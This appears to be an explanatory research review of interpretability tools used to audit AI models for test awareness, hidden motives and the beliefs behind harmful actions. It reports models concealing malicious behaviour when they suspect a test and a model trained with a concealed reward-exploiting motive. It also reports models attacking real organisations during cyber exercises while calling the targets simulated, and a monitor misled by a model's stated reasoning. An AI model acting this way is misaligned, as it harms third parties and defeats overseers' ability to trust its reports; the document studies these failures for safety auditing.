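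To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model grade the NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never voiced suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

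The researchers had no direct way to verify what the model believed, so they checked whether the rate changed when it should. They rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, for example by turning an exam question about an unknown compound into a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Across eleven tests, the rate fell or stayed the same, although several differences were small enough to be noise. They also added or subtracted a "this is a test" direction in the model's activations, and the rate rose or fell accordingly on all six tests they tried. The second check is weaker because it shows that the NLA can detect the concept when it has been added, but not that the concept was there before.

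The percentages mean little on their own because small error rates add up over many descriptions. If an NLA wrongly mentions a test in one description out of every 1,000, and the errors are independent, about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each would wrongly count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The real background rate seems to be similar, since two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

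### Removing the suspicion

A count of descriptions can't show whether the suspicion affected what the model did. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested for such an effect using the J-lens. During alignment tests, the lens showed words related to leverage, manipulation and panic even when nothing related to them appeared in the model's output. It sometimes also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers ablated the representations of "fake" and "fictional", the model showed some malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed.

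So the model's good behaviour in those tests depended partly on something the ablation removed. It is less clear whether the ablation removed a belief about being tested or, as the invited reviewer of the J-lens work warned, only stopped the model from writing that the situation looked staged. Either explanation is a problem for a release decision, because in both cases the test result depended on the model noticing the test.

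The lens also picked up signs of misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into two models. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please flawed graders, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. These words are easy to recognise when one already knows what is wrong with the model, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for could well miss them among thousands of ranked words.

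In another experiment, researchers predicted that if a model reasons with concepts it is ready to put into words, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it reasons without interruption. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when it wasn't interrupted, and "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens. Ablating those representations removed most of the improvement.

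### An audit with a known answer

An auditor's success rate can be measured only if someone already knows what the auditor should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive that earlier researchers had planted. The model exploits errors in reward models, which score answers during training. Its training began with invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

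The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model, use the tools provided for that run, and submit a report. To win, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models, rather than only list the habits.

According to Anthropic, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. If runs were independent, the chance of getting at least one correct report in ten attempts would be 75% at a 13% success rate and 26% at a 3% rate. But someone would still have to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones.

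Access to training data affected how much the NLA helped. When the agent could search only the early training documents, it often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. When it could search all the data, it tended to look in the later training stages, which didn't contain the study, and the NLA improved its chances of finding it. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of the set-ups, and the NLA didn't help the agent find significantly more of the odd habits. An internal tool is therefore most useful when the auditor can't search the training data or doesn't know where to look, which is true of most outside auditors.

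There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers revised the grading rules because an earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, and they checked the new rules against only 22 hand-graded reports. Second, the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it could have drawn on its own knowledge of the fictional study. The activations evidently mattered too, because NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Still, finding a motive in a verbaliser's output doesn't show that the motive influenced the model when it put chocolate in a recipe.

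### What a model believed about its targets

In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI wasn't yet sure when the model had understood its actions were real, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional.

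The remedy depends on the answer. Clearer test environments might be enough if the model made an honest mistake about where it was. If it suspected that the targets were real and attacked anyway, the problem is in the model.

AISI (2026) investigated this separately from Anthropic. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the exercise and studied the model's actions, its writing and its answers to questions about the limits of its task. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. This evidence from behaviour and text shows that what the model said conflicted with what it did,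 but it doesn't show what the model believed at the time.

Anthropic's September assessment provides internal evidence on the same model. It covers four other incidents, in which Anthropic's models attacked outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July, Anthropic had said the models appeared to believe the targets were part of a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' statements.

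In the most serious of these incidents, Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the transcript, on its own, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while in the original run the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence. Anthropic then edited the transcript just before the point where the model committed to its harmful plan, and had the model continue from there many times.

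| What the edited transcript contained | Model wrote that the target might be real | Model acted outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| No added evidence | about 11% | about 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | almost never | about 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | about 45% |

Although the model's stated view changed a great deal, it behaved almost the same way. It stopped taking the original route only when given a line explicitly stating that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

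Anthropic also read the model's activations with an NLA and the template lens. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model had explicitly called it simulated. The nearby text didn't contain the word "real" or question the simulation, so the NLA can't simply have copied the idea from that text.

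Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts, which seems right. In one example, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real payment page that had just loaded. That description could reflect the model's private judgement, but it could equally reflect the page itself, which was real and looked real. A useful control would be to run the NLA on transcripts where the environment was simulated and count how often it still outputs "real".

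The NLA's descriptions also suggested that the model was making excuses. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about its actions and it called them harmless, 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) gave a consistent signal of this, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may only have described the text. In another incident, an internal research model gave 210 answers in which it said that it wouldn't attack real targets and then carried on with its task. Ten of them gave the signal. There was no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison doesn't rule out that the NLA was only describing the text, because a model that stops has no reason to write an argument for continuing.

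Internal evidence therefore didn't establish what Mythos 5 believed. The edited transcripts were more informative because they showed which facts would have changed its behavior. They were clearer still for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It wrote openly that the company was real but assumed it had permission. With the unedited transcript, it contacted the company's systems in about 69% of reruns. The rate was about 67% after adding a record showing that the business was long established, about 23% after adding a notice that access was not permitted, and zero after adding an explicit prohibition from the operator.

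Reading a model's stated reasons can make oversight worse. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about 50%.

### Too much to read

These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the Mythos 5 transcript alone contains 1,881 actions. At about 500 tokens per description, an NLA would produce half a billion tokens to cover a million-token transcript at one layer. To search for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

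Sampling tokens reduces the compute needed but can miss the important passage. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. If the passage stating the suspicion makes up 1% of a long response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time. The NLA also produced descriptions that didn't mention a test for tokens right next to such passages, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

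Sparse autoencoders take less compute to run, but they produce a separate list of active features for each token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of readings, many of them about grammar or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to shorten the list with turn-averaged autoencoders, which are trained on the residual stream averaged over all the tokens in a turn (one complete message from the user or the model). If 100 features are active at a time, a 1,000-token turn gives 100 readings instead of 100,000.

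The researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder, ordinary and turn-averaged, on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model had to name the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it wrongly answered 95. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two kinds on a larger set of turns.

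| Test | Turn-averaged | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the right turn among ten from its features | 74% | 95% |
| Preferred as the more complete description of a turn | 77% | 23% |

The ordinary features did better at identification partly because they often contain specific words from the turn. An auditor who wants to know what a turn was about would probably prefer the averaged features. Averaging also improved the features on turns 150 times longer than the average training turn. Anthropic describes this as early work, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

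Averaging a feature's strength over a turn makes decisions harder to trace. If a feature has strength 10 on five tokens out of 1,000 and zero on the rest, its average strength is only 0.05, so an auditor could miss a brief doubt about whether a target is real. Even when a feature is visible in the average, the average doesn't show where in the turn it was active. The method could help an auditor choose which turns to examine more closely, but the auditor would still have to examine them.

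### Narrower questions

None of these audits reconstructed the full computation behind a decision, and some researchers no longer expect to. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now picks problems that matter directly for safety and suit its skills, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are test problems that stand in for the real one. Much of this work doesn't involve taking apart a model's mechanisms. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stresses that proxy tasks can be tested on today's models. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, the team's leader sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI models are thinking.

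Anthropic's use of NLAs involves a similar trade-off. NLAs can't reveal the algorithm a model uses, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose using them to generate hypotheses quickly, then testing those hypotheses with more resource-intensive methods, as the team did with the sum whose answer was 491.

One argument for the older aim is that nobody can predict what understanding will be useful for. A reader commenting on the DeepMind essay asks what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had needed to say in advance how their theories would change the world, or had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that work on a model's internals takes a lot of resources. If that work has to compete on practical scores with methods that ignore the internals, researchers will keep whatever scores well, even if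 it explains nothing. The essay argues that NLAs fail by both standards, because they are opaque themselves and can produce false claims.

The auditing benchmark suggests that this goes too far on the practical side, since the NLA raised the success rate at least fourfold when the agent had no training data. But the benchmark also supports the objection about understanding, because an agent earns credit for naming the motive, not for showing how it led to a particular answer. In the Mythos 5 investigation, Anthropic needed to determine what the model believed at a particular moment. It had no score to rely on and needed the kind of understanding that the narrower approach postpones.

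### Who can check the findings

Outsiders can check some of this evidence. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read what the model wrote and judge whether its reasons were sound. It has also released code for training NLAs, along with finished NLAs for several open models. Outsiders can use these to test the method, but they can't repeat the Mythos 5 readings without that model's activations.

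AISI has more access because it can test Anthropic's models itself. It did so in its own copies of the exercise, which gave the finding about invalid reasons a second source outside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four other incidents independently. Under the agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks, METR can read transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

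Anthropic's summary of the agreement doesn't mention activations or the tools for reading them. METR can check most of the behavioural evidence with transcripts and interviews. To check the claim that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts, METR would also need to run an NLA on the saved activations, or have Anthropic run one following METR's instructions. Either way, the check would need to include the control on transcripts where the environment really was simulated.
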